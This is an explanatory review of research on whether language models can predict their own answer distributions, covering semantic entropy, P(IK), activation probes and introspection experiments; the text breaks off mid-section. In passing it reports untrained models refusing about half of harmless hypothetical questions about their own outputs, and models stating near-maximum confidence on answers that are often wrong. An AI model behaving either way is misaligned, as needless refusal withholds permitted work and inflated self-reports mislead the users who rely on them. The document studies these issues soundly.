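# Whether language models can predict their own output distribution without sampling

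## What an answer distribution is and what predicting it involves

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same question differently each time someone asks it. Researchers often use the spread of the repeated answers to measure the model's uncertainty, so a model that names the same city every time is considered more certain than one that names five different cities. Collecting the answers is expensive because each one takes a full run of the model. In a number of experiments, researchers have therefore tried to forecast the spread from a single query, either by asking the model or by reading its internal states. A good forecast would save money. It might also be evidence that a language model has information about its own workings, though that is much harder to establish.

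### From next-token probabilities to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate step then chooses one. *Heads or Tails* (2025) formalizes this step as a function that takes the model's next-token distribution and a random number between 0 and 1, and returns one token. The token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. With the random numbers fixed, the whole procedure is deterministic, so the variation between answers comes from numbers that the network never receives. Even someone who knew everything about the network could not say in advance which answer a particular run will give, but they could hope to forecast how often each answer would come up over many runs.

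Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities before a token is drawn. The decoding software divides each token's raw score by the temperature T, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1 have about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1, and sampling produces the greedy answer, which is the answer obtained by always taking the most probable next token.

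Many different texts can end in the same answer, so the probability of an answer is a sum. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, write it in essentially this form:

P(a | x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over all texts y for which A(y) = a

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete reply including any reasoning, and A(y) is the reply's final answer. π(y | x) is the probability of that exact reply at the chosen temperature, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The values P(a | x) for all possible answers make up the answer distribution. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses the same construction and adds an outcome for replies from which its software can't extract a valid answer.

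The greedy answer need not be the most common one, because an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that give it. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a reply can open in three ways, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The most probable opening always leads to Lyon, and the other two always lead to Paris. The greedy answer is then Lyon, but Paris has a probability of 0.60. At a temperature of 0.25, Lyon's probability rises to 0.58, making it the more common answer. An answer distribution is therefore defined only for a given temperature.

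The sum is easy with three openings but infeasible with real text, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty*. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 different replies of 20 tokens, and a model that reasons before it answers may write thousands of tokens. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish with negligible probability, but an observer has no general way to find which of the others end in "Paris" except to generate them.

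### Measuring the distribution by sampling

In practice, then, researchers draw a number of replies and count. Suppose that ten replies to a question about the capital of France give Paris seven times, Lyon twice and Marseille once. The estimated shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their entropy, a single number for how widely the answers spread, is

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats,

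where the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and three equally common ones ln 3, or about 1.10.

Counting presupposes a rule for when two replies give the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues treat replies as equivalent when each implies the other in the context of the question, and use a small language model to judge this; its verdicts matched hand labels in 93% of cases on one set of questions and 96% on another. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the sampled answers after this grouping:

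SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the groups c,

with p(c | x) the total probability of all texts in a group. In their example a model says "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating the three strings as different gives an entropy of 0.94, and grouping the first two gives 0.33. When an observer cannot see the probabilities, the fraction of sampled replies in each group takes their place. The grouping can still go wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give a case in which some replies dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and another just to 1998. Their method counted two meanings, and the model came out as uncertain.

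Another ten replies about the capital of France would probably give different counts. The standard error of a share p measured from n replies is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Paris, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 0.14, and a 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. A hundred replies would reduce the standard error to about 0.05 but take ten times as much compute.

Small samples also tend to make entropy look lower than it is, because they miss rare answers. An answer with a true share of 5% is missing from ten replies about 60% of the time. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared semantic entropies from ten replies with values from a hundred, which stood in for the unknown true values. On a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each, the typical (root-mean-square) gap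 was between 1.3 and 1.4 depending on the model, which is more than the entropy of the Paris example. A correction adapted from ecology, where counting unseen species poses the same problem, cut the mean squared error on these questions by more than half.

The "true" value used to score a forecast is therefore itself an estimate, so even a perfect forecast will usually show some error. If the real shares were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a forecast of exactly those figures would still differ from the shares counted in ten replies by about 0.14 on average, in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). Arabi and colleagues, who train models to sample from a prescribed distribution, correct for this by subtracting the distance that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws.

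### Answers of a single token

The sum for each answer has only one term when every possible answer is a single token, such as Heads or Tails or the letter of a multiple-choice option, and the model must answer immediately. The next-token probabilities are then the answer distribution, so an observer with access to them can get it in one pass without sampling error. Arabi and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They asked it to draw from a coin that lands heads with a probability of 0.005, and it gave Heads a probability of 0.678.

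Unlike the observer, the model cannot read the probabilities directly. Only the chosen token is added to the text that the network processes next, so if someone then asks how likely Heads was, the input does not contain the figure 0.678. Later computation in the same conversation can use some intermediate results from the earlier step, but these do not include the final probabilities. In a new conversation, those results are unavailable too. In either case, the model has to recompute or estimate the figure.

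Outside researchers are also losing access to log-probabilities and temperature settings, at least for commercial models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, although one user still gets some from GPT-5.1. Another thread there, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, records a similar error for the temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic removed from Claude Opus 4.7. Experiments that need exact probabilities or a chosen temperature therefore have to rely largely on open-weight models, which researchers can run themselves.

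### Shares, spread and correctness

A forecast may concern the share of each answer, the overall spread, or the chance of being right. The shares determine the spread, but the spread does not determine the shares, and neither of them determines correctness. Four imaginary sets of ten replies about the capital of France make this plain:

| Ten replies | Share of the commonest answer | Entropy (nats) | Share correct |
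|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 7, Lyon 2, Marseille 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| Lyon 7, Paris 2, Marseille 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Paris 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Lyon 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Unanimous wrong answers like those in the last row occur regularly. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen more replies to each question a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent when all fifteen meant the same as the greedy answer. In larger models, errors that varied between replies were much rarer, while self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more frequent.

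Tan and colleagues then tested how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent errors. Scores can fall below 0.5 because a unanimous error has the lowest possible entropy, while some right answers come with a little variation. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that the measure detects arbitrary errors, and say it does not help when a model is wrong in the same way every time.

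Written reasoning makes a model's wrong answers agree more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. The study used two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, turning reasoning on raised this chance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model, and it rose in all ten pairings of model size and question set. The models were also wrong less often when they reasoned, so majority voting lost little overall. Because the same weights can have two quite different answer distributions for one question, a forecast has to specify whether it is for answers with or without reasoning.

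The choice of target also determines what calibration means. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match measured frequencies, which can be either how often it gives a particular answer or how often its answers are correct. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses the second sense, in which a model that reports 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. In the second row of the table, a model that gave Lyon a probability of 70% would predict exactly how often it gives that answer, but its confidence would be misplaced because Lyon is wrong. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee either kind of calibration, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the stated probabilities, and halving them all would leave that ranking unchanged.

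For each question, Ni and colleagues measured what share of the same twenty replies agreed with the greedy answer and what share were correct. The two shares were highly correlated across questions, though agreement was generally higher than accuracy. A forecaster built to predict one will therefore tend to predict the other fairly well, so success at predicting correctness is weak evidence that a forecast follows the answer distribution.

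### Ways of forecasting from one query

The simplest method is to ask the model to write down its prediction. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a study of introspection in language models, includes a prompt to predict the first, second or third word of the model's own answer without thinking the answer through. In another prompt, the model is given an ethical dilemma and must predict the probabilities it will assign to two actions once it has reasoned step by step.

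A question that tests whether a model can predict its answer distribution must ask about the model's own replies, because models can also describe other distributions. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models describe the spread of a population's survey responses far better than they reproduce it, because their answers collapse to a single output when they are repeatedly asked for individual responses. To predict its own replies accurately, such a model would have to assign nearly all the probability to that output, however varied the population's responses are.

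Researchers can also add an output to the model and train it to make the prediction. Ni and colleagues attached one to the final layer and trained it, along with small adjustments to the rest of the network, to predict the share of sampled replies that agree with the greedy answer. It makes this prediction at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything.

A probe is a small predictor trained on a model's activations, the internal numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Training the probe does not change the model. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten replies per question, labelled the semantic entropy of each set as high or low, and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from activations. One version used activations from before the reply began. The predictors in *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) also use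 activations from before the reply, and they forecast the distribution of the activations that sampled answers will produce. A successful probe shows that an outside predictor can extract the information, but not whether the model uses it.

Written reasoning makes forecasting hard to distinguish from sampling. A model that works through the question before it states a forecast has in effect drawn one reply, and if it tries several approaches and counts the resulting answers, it has drawn several. In the Paris example, a single draw gives the most common answer 70% of the time, so a model can often name that answer without any self-knowledge. The dilemma prompt in *Me, Myself, and π* tells the model not to solve the problem yet, but it also asks for the final probabilities "after you have reasoned", so the model may still work through the problem first. With some recent models, an experimenter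 cannot rule this out. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users can reduce the depth of the model's thinking but cannot switch it off, and that Claude Fable 5.1 has the same restriction.

A forecast made without written reasoning might still come from self-simulation, in which the model computes its response internally and derives the requested property from it. It could also come from the question alone, since even a person who had never used the model could guess that an obscure question will get more varied answers than a famous one. A forecast's accuracy alone does not show which explanation is right. The model may have privileged access to its own uncertainty, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same text and behavioural record lacks. Or the forecast may rest on a learned correlate, a cue such as the question's apparent difficulty that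 goes along with the spread of answers but does not depend on the states that produce it.

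## Training a model on how often its sampled answers were right or agreed

Researchers can train a model to predict a property of its answer distribution from a single query, without sampling at that point. They first sample many answers to each of a large set of training questions, score them, and train the model to predict the score from the question. The score may be the share of answers that were correct, which estimates the total probability of all the right answers. It may also be the share that agreed with one particular answer, usually the greedy answer or the most common one, which estimates that answer's probability and doesn't require an answer key.

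### Forecasting the share of correct answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models at Anthropic to predict what fraction of their answers to a question would be correct when sampled at a temperature of 1. They called this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer.

For each training question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled thirty answers from the model. If twenty were right, the question entered the training set twenty times with the label "I know" and ten times with the label "I don't know". The training loss for these thirty copies is −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability of "I know". This loss is smallest when p is 20/30, so training moves the forecast towards the measured share of right answers, even though each label is only a yes or no. They added a new output to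 the network, trained the whole network along with it, and read the forecast at the last token of the question, before the model had written any answer. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped the idea after early experiments showed no major gains.

The largest model had 52 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues trained one version on trivia questions alone and another on a wider mix that added arithmetic, LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and writing short Python functions. Neither training set included GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The AUROCs in the table measure how well the forecasts separate questions the model usually answers correctly from those it usually doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 would score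 0.25.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia training only | AUROC, wider training | Brier, trivia training only | Brier, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

A model can learn to make this forecast for the kind of question it trained on, but transfer to other kinds is uneven. After training on trivia alone, the forecasts ranked arithmetic questions very well but ranked LAMBADA questions only slightly better than chance. The LAMBADA forecasts were also so low throughout that their Brier score was worse than that of a constant 0.5 forecast. Training on more kinds of questions improved the ranking on GSM8K too, but the forecasts there went from mostly too low to too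 high. The GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should because the model failed most of the problems, so a low forecast nearly always scored well. Ranking on unfamiliar tasks generally improved with model size.

Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example of how P(IK) can mislead. Suppose someone asks a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100, meaning a whole number with divisors other than 1 and itself. Seventy-four of the hundred numbers are composite, so a model that picks one at random will be right about three times in four. Its P(IK) is then about 0.75, even if it doesn't know what a composite number is.

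The example also shows that correct answers can be widely spread when a question has many of them. A model that picks at random from the composites has a P(IK) of 1 and an entropy of about 4.3 nats, close to the 4.6 nats (ln 100) for random picks from the whole range. A model that answers 4 every time also has a P(IK) of 1, but its entropy is 0. On a question with a single right answer, a P(IK) near 1 does imply that nearly all samples agree, but a P(IK) near 0 can occur whether the samples agree on a wrong answer or vary widely.

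The forecast also depends on what else is in the prompt. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, though the training had included no such articles. Good hints for a GSM8K problem also raised P(IK), misleading hints raised it less, and hints from another problem lowered it. So P(IK) is not a fixed rating of a topic's obscurity. But a person with no access to the model's internal states would also raise their estimate after seeing the article.

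### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues recognized that the added output might be learning how hard a question is in general. To check, they took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data. One had been trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset. The other had been trained on one pass through that dataset, mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web pages. Each model was then trained to predict its own results on TriviaQA.

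The two models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so the informative questions are those that only one of them gets right. Only model A answered 650 questions correctly, and only model B answered another 826 correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model forecast its own knowledge better than the other's, but only by about six percentage points, and its average P(IK) was below 0.5 even on the questions that it alone got right.

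Even this small difference may not come from internal access. A's forecaster started from A's network, but it also learned from A's results. An outsider who had studied the same results might have noticed, for example, that A does well on sport and badly on opera, and made some of the same distinctions.

In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained both models on A's results and, separately, on B's results. For A's results, the starting model made almost no difference: the AUROC was 0.8633 from A and 0.8631 from B. For B's results, starting from B gave 0.8717 and starting from A gave 0.8460. They call the outcome mixed but encouraging. B may be a somewhat better starting point for any forecast of this kind, which would hide an advantage of A on its own results. If the two effects simply add, the own-model advantage is about 0.013 and B's general advantage is about the same. Kadavath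 and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so an effect this small could easily be noise. In any case, starting from the other model lowered the AUROC only slightly.

### Reading correctness from another model's activations

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a larger comparison of this kind, using probes instead of retrained models. They tested three open models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. To predict whether Llama's greedy answer would be right, they trained one probe on Llama's activations at the last token of the question and others on Gemma's or Qwen's activations for the same question. They trained another probe on an embedding model, which turns text into a numerical summary and does not answer questions. All these probes learned from Llama's results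 and differed only in which model's activations they read. Other researchers have applied the same logic, called cross-prediction, to the content of a model's responses.

On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no dependable advantage over probes on other models' activations. The outside probes matched them for all three models in mathematics and for every model except Gemma on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were also the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness in seven of nine factual comparisons. This suggests that Gemma's activations represent questions more richly in general, rather than containing special information about Gemma.

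Ashuach and colleagues argue that such a test cannot detect privileged access even if it exists, because the models are usually right or wrong on the same questions. Their correctness matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. If a probe could predict perfectly from Gemma's activations whether Gemma would be right, its predictions would also be correct for Llama on about eighty of a hundred factual questions, without any information about Llama, and wrong on the other twenty. Any private information in Gemma's activations would therefore serve as a stand-in for Llama's on most questions.

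They therefore scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They still trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on the disagreements could learn to invert the other model's signal. On the disagreements, the own-model probe beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but it had no advantage in mathematics.

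The own-model advantage on factual questions is small. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to the comparison, the advantage averaged over layers was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and all of these differences were statistically significant. On Mintaka, the third factual dataset, only one of the four models kept a significant advantage.

The absolute scores matter more than the gaps for the question of access. Ashuach and colleagues also express each gap as a percentage of the distance between the outside probe's score and a perfect score, which makes it possible to calculate the scores. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the outside probes score roughly 0.46 to 0.56 and the own-model probes roughly 0.49 to 0.57. Even at the best layers, the own-model probes reach only about 0.53 to 0.61. A model's own activations therefore barely separate right answers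 from wrong ones on the questions where shared difficulty doesn't help.

Contested questions might be harder, and difficulty might favour the own-model probe for an unrelated reason. Ashuach and colleagues reply that difficulty should hurt every probe equally, whereas the outside probes' performance fell much more. But selecting questions on which the two models disagree contributes to that fall, because any sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will answer correctly then predicts the wrong result for Llama. The gap still suggests that activations carry some model-specific information, but its size reflects both the useful information in a model's own activations and the misleading information in the other model's.

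The layers where the gap appears are consistent with an explanation based on memory. On factual questions, the gap is close to zero in the early layers and grows from about the tenth to fifteenth layer onwards, where earlier research locates the recall of facts. For mathematics, no layer shows a consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that a problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which is available to any model. Another possibility is that the model has little private information at the last token of the question, when it may have begun to retrieve a fact but has not worked through a problem that will take hundreds of tokens to solve. The result for GSM1K, a set of a thousand school problems, is also based on only 142 to 216 contested questions per pair of models.

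In a further control, Ashuach and colleagues tested how much of the prediction comes from the subject of the question. They kept only each question's names and nouns, put these into a neutral sentence, and trained probes on the model's activations for that sentence. On the three factual sets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. Familiarity with the people and things mentioned evidently explains much of the signal. The signal could still be private to the model, because a name may be common in one model's training data and rare in another's.

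### Training a model to write down its confidence

Chatbot users see only text, not the number that an added output or a probe gives researchers. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to write a useful confidence percentage after its answer. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of a thousand trivia questions, although only 57.2% of its answers were right. Its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554. A probe on the last layer at the end of the answer reached 0.805, so the activations held information about correctness that the written percentages lacked.

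Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions at a temperature of 0.7 and converted the number of correct answers into a target percentage, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The model then trained on texts that gave its most common answer to a question, followed by that percentage. Cacioli had filed the method and the rules for judging it before collecting the data. One rule kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not train on false statements.

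That rule removed nearly all the questions with low targets. Of the 1,107 questions left, 963 had ten correct answers out of ten, so at least 87% of the training texts ended in the same figure, 95%. A model can reduce its loss on such data by writing 95% for every question, and this one more or less did. The AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6%. Under the rules Cacioli had set, the project should have stopped.

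Cacioli instead put the 893 excluded questions back and trained again. Because this change came after the failure, Cacioli presents the result as exploratory. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control trained on the same answers with shuffled percentages stayed at 0.501, so the improvement depended on pairing each question with its correct percentage. The entropy of the model's first answer token, which also takes only one pass, had an AUROC of 0.701.

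The retrained model used only two percentages. It wrote 5% for 494 questions, of which it got 22.3% right, and 95% for 498 questions, of which it got 77.1% right. It had learned to sort questions into two groups, but neither percentage matched how often it was right. It could learn little else from the training data, because the ten answers were all right or all wrong on about 85% of the questions. Cacioli notes that the model may recognize surface features of questions that it always gets right. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 percentage points, so the training also changed the answers that the percentages describe.

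Cacioli's description of the method says that these targets count correct answers, which requires an answer key. This contradicts the paper's claim that the targets, which it calls "self-consistency", come from the model's own sampling distribution and not from an external correctness oracle. If ten samples all named Lyon as the capital of France, an agreement label would be at its maximum, but Cacioli's target would be 5%. The experiment therefore has the same aim as P(IK), except that the model states its confidence in writing, after answering.

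In Cacioli's study, ten-sample "self-consistency" is the number of the ten samples that were right according to the answer key. This count predicts whether one more answer is right with an AUROC of 0.999, and Cacioli describes the trained percentages as recovering about three quarters of that signal. Agreement between samples, measured without the answer key, predicts correctness much less well.

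### Training on agreement, then correcting

Ni and colleagues first trained the output they added to the model, described earlier, on agreement among sampled answers, using more than 560,000 questions and no answer key. They then continued training on only a thousand questions, with the share of sampled answers that were correct as the target. The table gives the AUROC for correctness with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average covers five question sets that also supplied training questions, three of which have their own columns. The questions in 2WikiMultihopQA combine several facts, and those in ParaRel are built from templates.

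| Source of the confidence score | Questions with correctness labels | Average | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | ParaRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty samples drawn for the test question | 0 | 0.736 | 0.902 | 0.554 | 0.629 |
| Output trained on agreement | 0 | 0.712 | 0.862 | 0.544 | 0.621 |
| Output trained on correctness | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.762 | 0.786 |
| Output trained on agreement, then correctness | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.821 | 0.843 |
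| Output trained on correctness | over 560,000 | 0.862 | 0.890 | 0.840 | 0.881 |

One pass through the trained model was nearly as good as twenty samples. Further training on a thousand correctness labels brought the model within 0.02 of the score obtained with more than 560,000 labels. Ni and colleagues interpret this as teaching the model to express a confidence it already has, and then calibrating that confidence.

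Their scores measure how well the output separates right answers from wrong ones, not how closely it matches the share of samples that agree. There is some indirect evidence that the output does follow agreement. On 2WikiMultihopQA, agreement predicts correctness poorly, and the output trained on agreement does equally poorly. An output trained on correctness reached 0.762 with only a thousand labels, which shows that the questions contain enough information to do better. If the first stage had taught the model to predict correctness, its score there should have been higher.

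Training also smooths out the noise of small samples. When Ni and colleagues used only two samples per question, agreement between them had an average AUROC of 0.680, but an output that had trained on these rough labels reached 0.707. With twenty samples per training question it reached 0.712, hardly more. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives the mathematical reason. Let S be the true probability that a new sample agrees with the model's answer, and let B be 1 if one new sample agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The average of B for a given question and answer is S, so for any score U computed from that question and answer,

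E[B | U] = E[S | U].

Fitting a curve to enough of these yes-or-no observations therefore recovers the average agreement at each value of the score, even though a single observation gives very little information about its own question.

By the same equation, the fitted curve gives the average agreement over all questions with the same score. Even if the score reflected only how obscure a question sounds, the forecasts would still be right on average for questions that sound equally obscure. Showing that Ni and colleagues' output draws on the model's own states would require training another model on the same agreement labels, as Kadavath and colleagues did with correctness labels.

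### Where stated confidence and agreement part

Most chatbots have had no such training on their own samples, and users just ask them how confident they are. Users usually mean how likely the answer is to be correct, so even a perfect reply would differ from the rate at which the model's sampled answers agree wherever the model repeats the same mistake. In current models, stated confidence and the agreement rate also differ for other reasons, some of which have little to do with knowledge.

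*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among ten samples, and probes on activations in five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Stated confidence was almost unrelated to the other two, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.086 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Agreement and the probes were moderately correlated in most combinations of model and question set.

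Much of the problem is how the models use the scale. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, so it varied too little to track anything. Confidence in one format was also at best weakly correlated with confidence in another, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. In the third format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. A model that was really 90% confident should always have answered, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

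On 842 questions for which all three signals were available, Ghosh and colleagues measured resolution, which is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy. A signal that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones scores 0. With an overall accuracy of 28%, a perfect signal would score about 0.20. Sample agreement scored 0.064, the probes 0.052 and stated confidence 0.032. Stated confidence looked better calibrated than agreement because, after the researchers rescaled it to match measured accuracy, it stayed close to the overall average. Confidence that barely varies can match accuracy on average while doing little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

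Models that reason before they answer give more informative percentages. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. For the most common answer among the samples, they compared the average confidence figure with the share of samples that gave that answer. The combined score is the mean of the two. The numbers in the table are AUROCs for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

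| Subject | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement between answers worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Some of the gain could come from averaging out noise. But outside mathematics, stated confidence had almost stopped improving by the fifth sample, so little noise was left to remove, and adding agreement still raised the score by about 0.04. The two signals therefore seem to contain partly different information about whether an answer is right.

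On hard questions, a model's samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from GPT-4.1 family models, with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On a few questions, every sample from every participant gave the same wrong letter, although the participants had written their own prompts and used different models. Ding warns that some GPQA questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so not every one of these cases is a model's error.

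Some of this agreement reflects an option's letter more than its content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and sampled again. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. A model's answer distribution on a multiple-choice test can therefore depend on the order of the options, and a forecast based only on the model's knowledge of the subject would miss that.

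Unanimous errors also occur in models newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from early 2025. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions, with a confidence figure for each answer, and then drew three more answers to every question. The AUROC of stated confidence for correctness was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Sonnet 5. For agreement it was 0.765 and 0.790.

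This reverses the order that Ghosh and colleagues found, though the models are much stronger and three extra samples allow only four possible levels of agreement. DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Sonnet 5 only eight, so one or two different answers could shift the scores noticeably. All three extra samples repeated the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's errors and in two of Sonnet 5's. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked about confidence again in equivalent words, between 4% and 9% of the stated confidence figures crossed a threshold of 0.8.

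## Models trained to predict their own responses

A model can also learn to predict what its response will be, rather than whether the response will be right or will recur. This is a better test of self-knowledge because the question's difficulty is less of a clue. Someone who knows a question is hard can guess that a model will get it wrong, but can't use difficulty to guess which animal the model will name when asked for one. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) used arbitrary choices like this to test whether language models have privileged access to their own behaviour.

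### The hypothetical question

The experiment starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request to name the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model what the second letter of its response to that prompt would be. If the model's greedy answer is Togo, the correct prediction is "o". The model cannot look up its earlier response because the two conversations share no text.

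Binder and colleagues asked for a property of the response, such as its second letter, because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the hypothetical wording and just answer the prompt. To give the second letter, the model has to work out its response and then identify the letter. The researchers also asked for the first or third letter, one of the first three words, or whether a number would be even. For multiple-choice prompts, the model had to predict whether its choice would be one of two named options, or whether it would favour something such as wealth or short-term gain.

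The model also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Otherwise it could write "Togo" and read off the letter, which would be sampling a response rather than predicting it.

Binder and colleagues trained the model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions, each paired with the correct property of the model's own greedy answer. The prompts came from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colours, choices about wealth, choices about power, and school science questions. They then tested the model on six other datasets, including story sentences, sequences of animals and university-level exam questions. The properties stayed the same, so a model trained to give the second letter of a country was tested on giving the second letter of an animal.

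The researchers compared accuracy with a baseline that always guesses the model's most common answer to that type of question. If a model continues 80% of number sequences with an even number, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time and requires no knowledge of the particular sequence. Before training, the models did about as well as this baseline. Training raised accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Some of this improvement probably came from refusing less often, since untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the researchers scored each refusal as a wrong prediction.

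### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

A model may become more accurate after training only because it has learned patterns in its own responses from the examples. Another model could learn the same patterns, so Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and compared how accurately each predicted the first one's responses.

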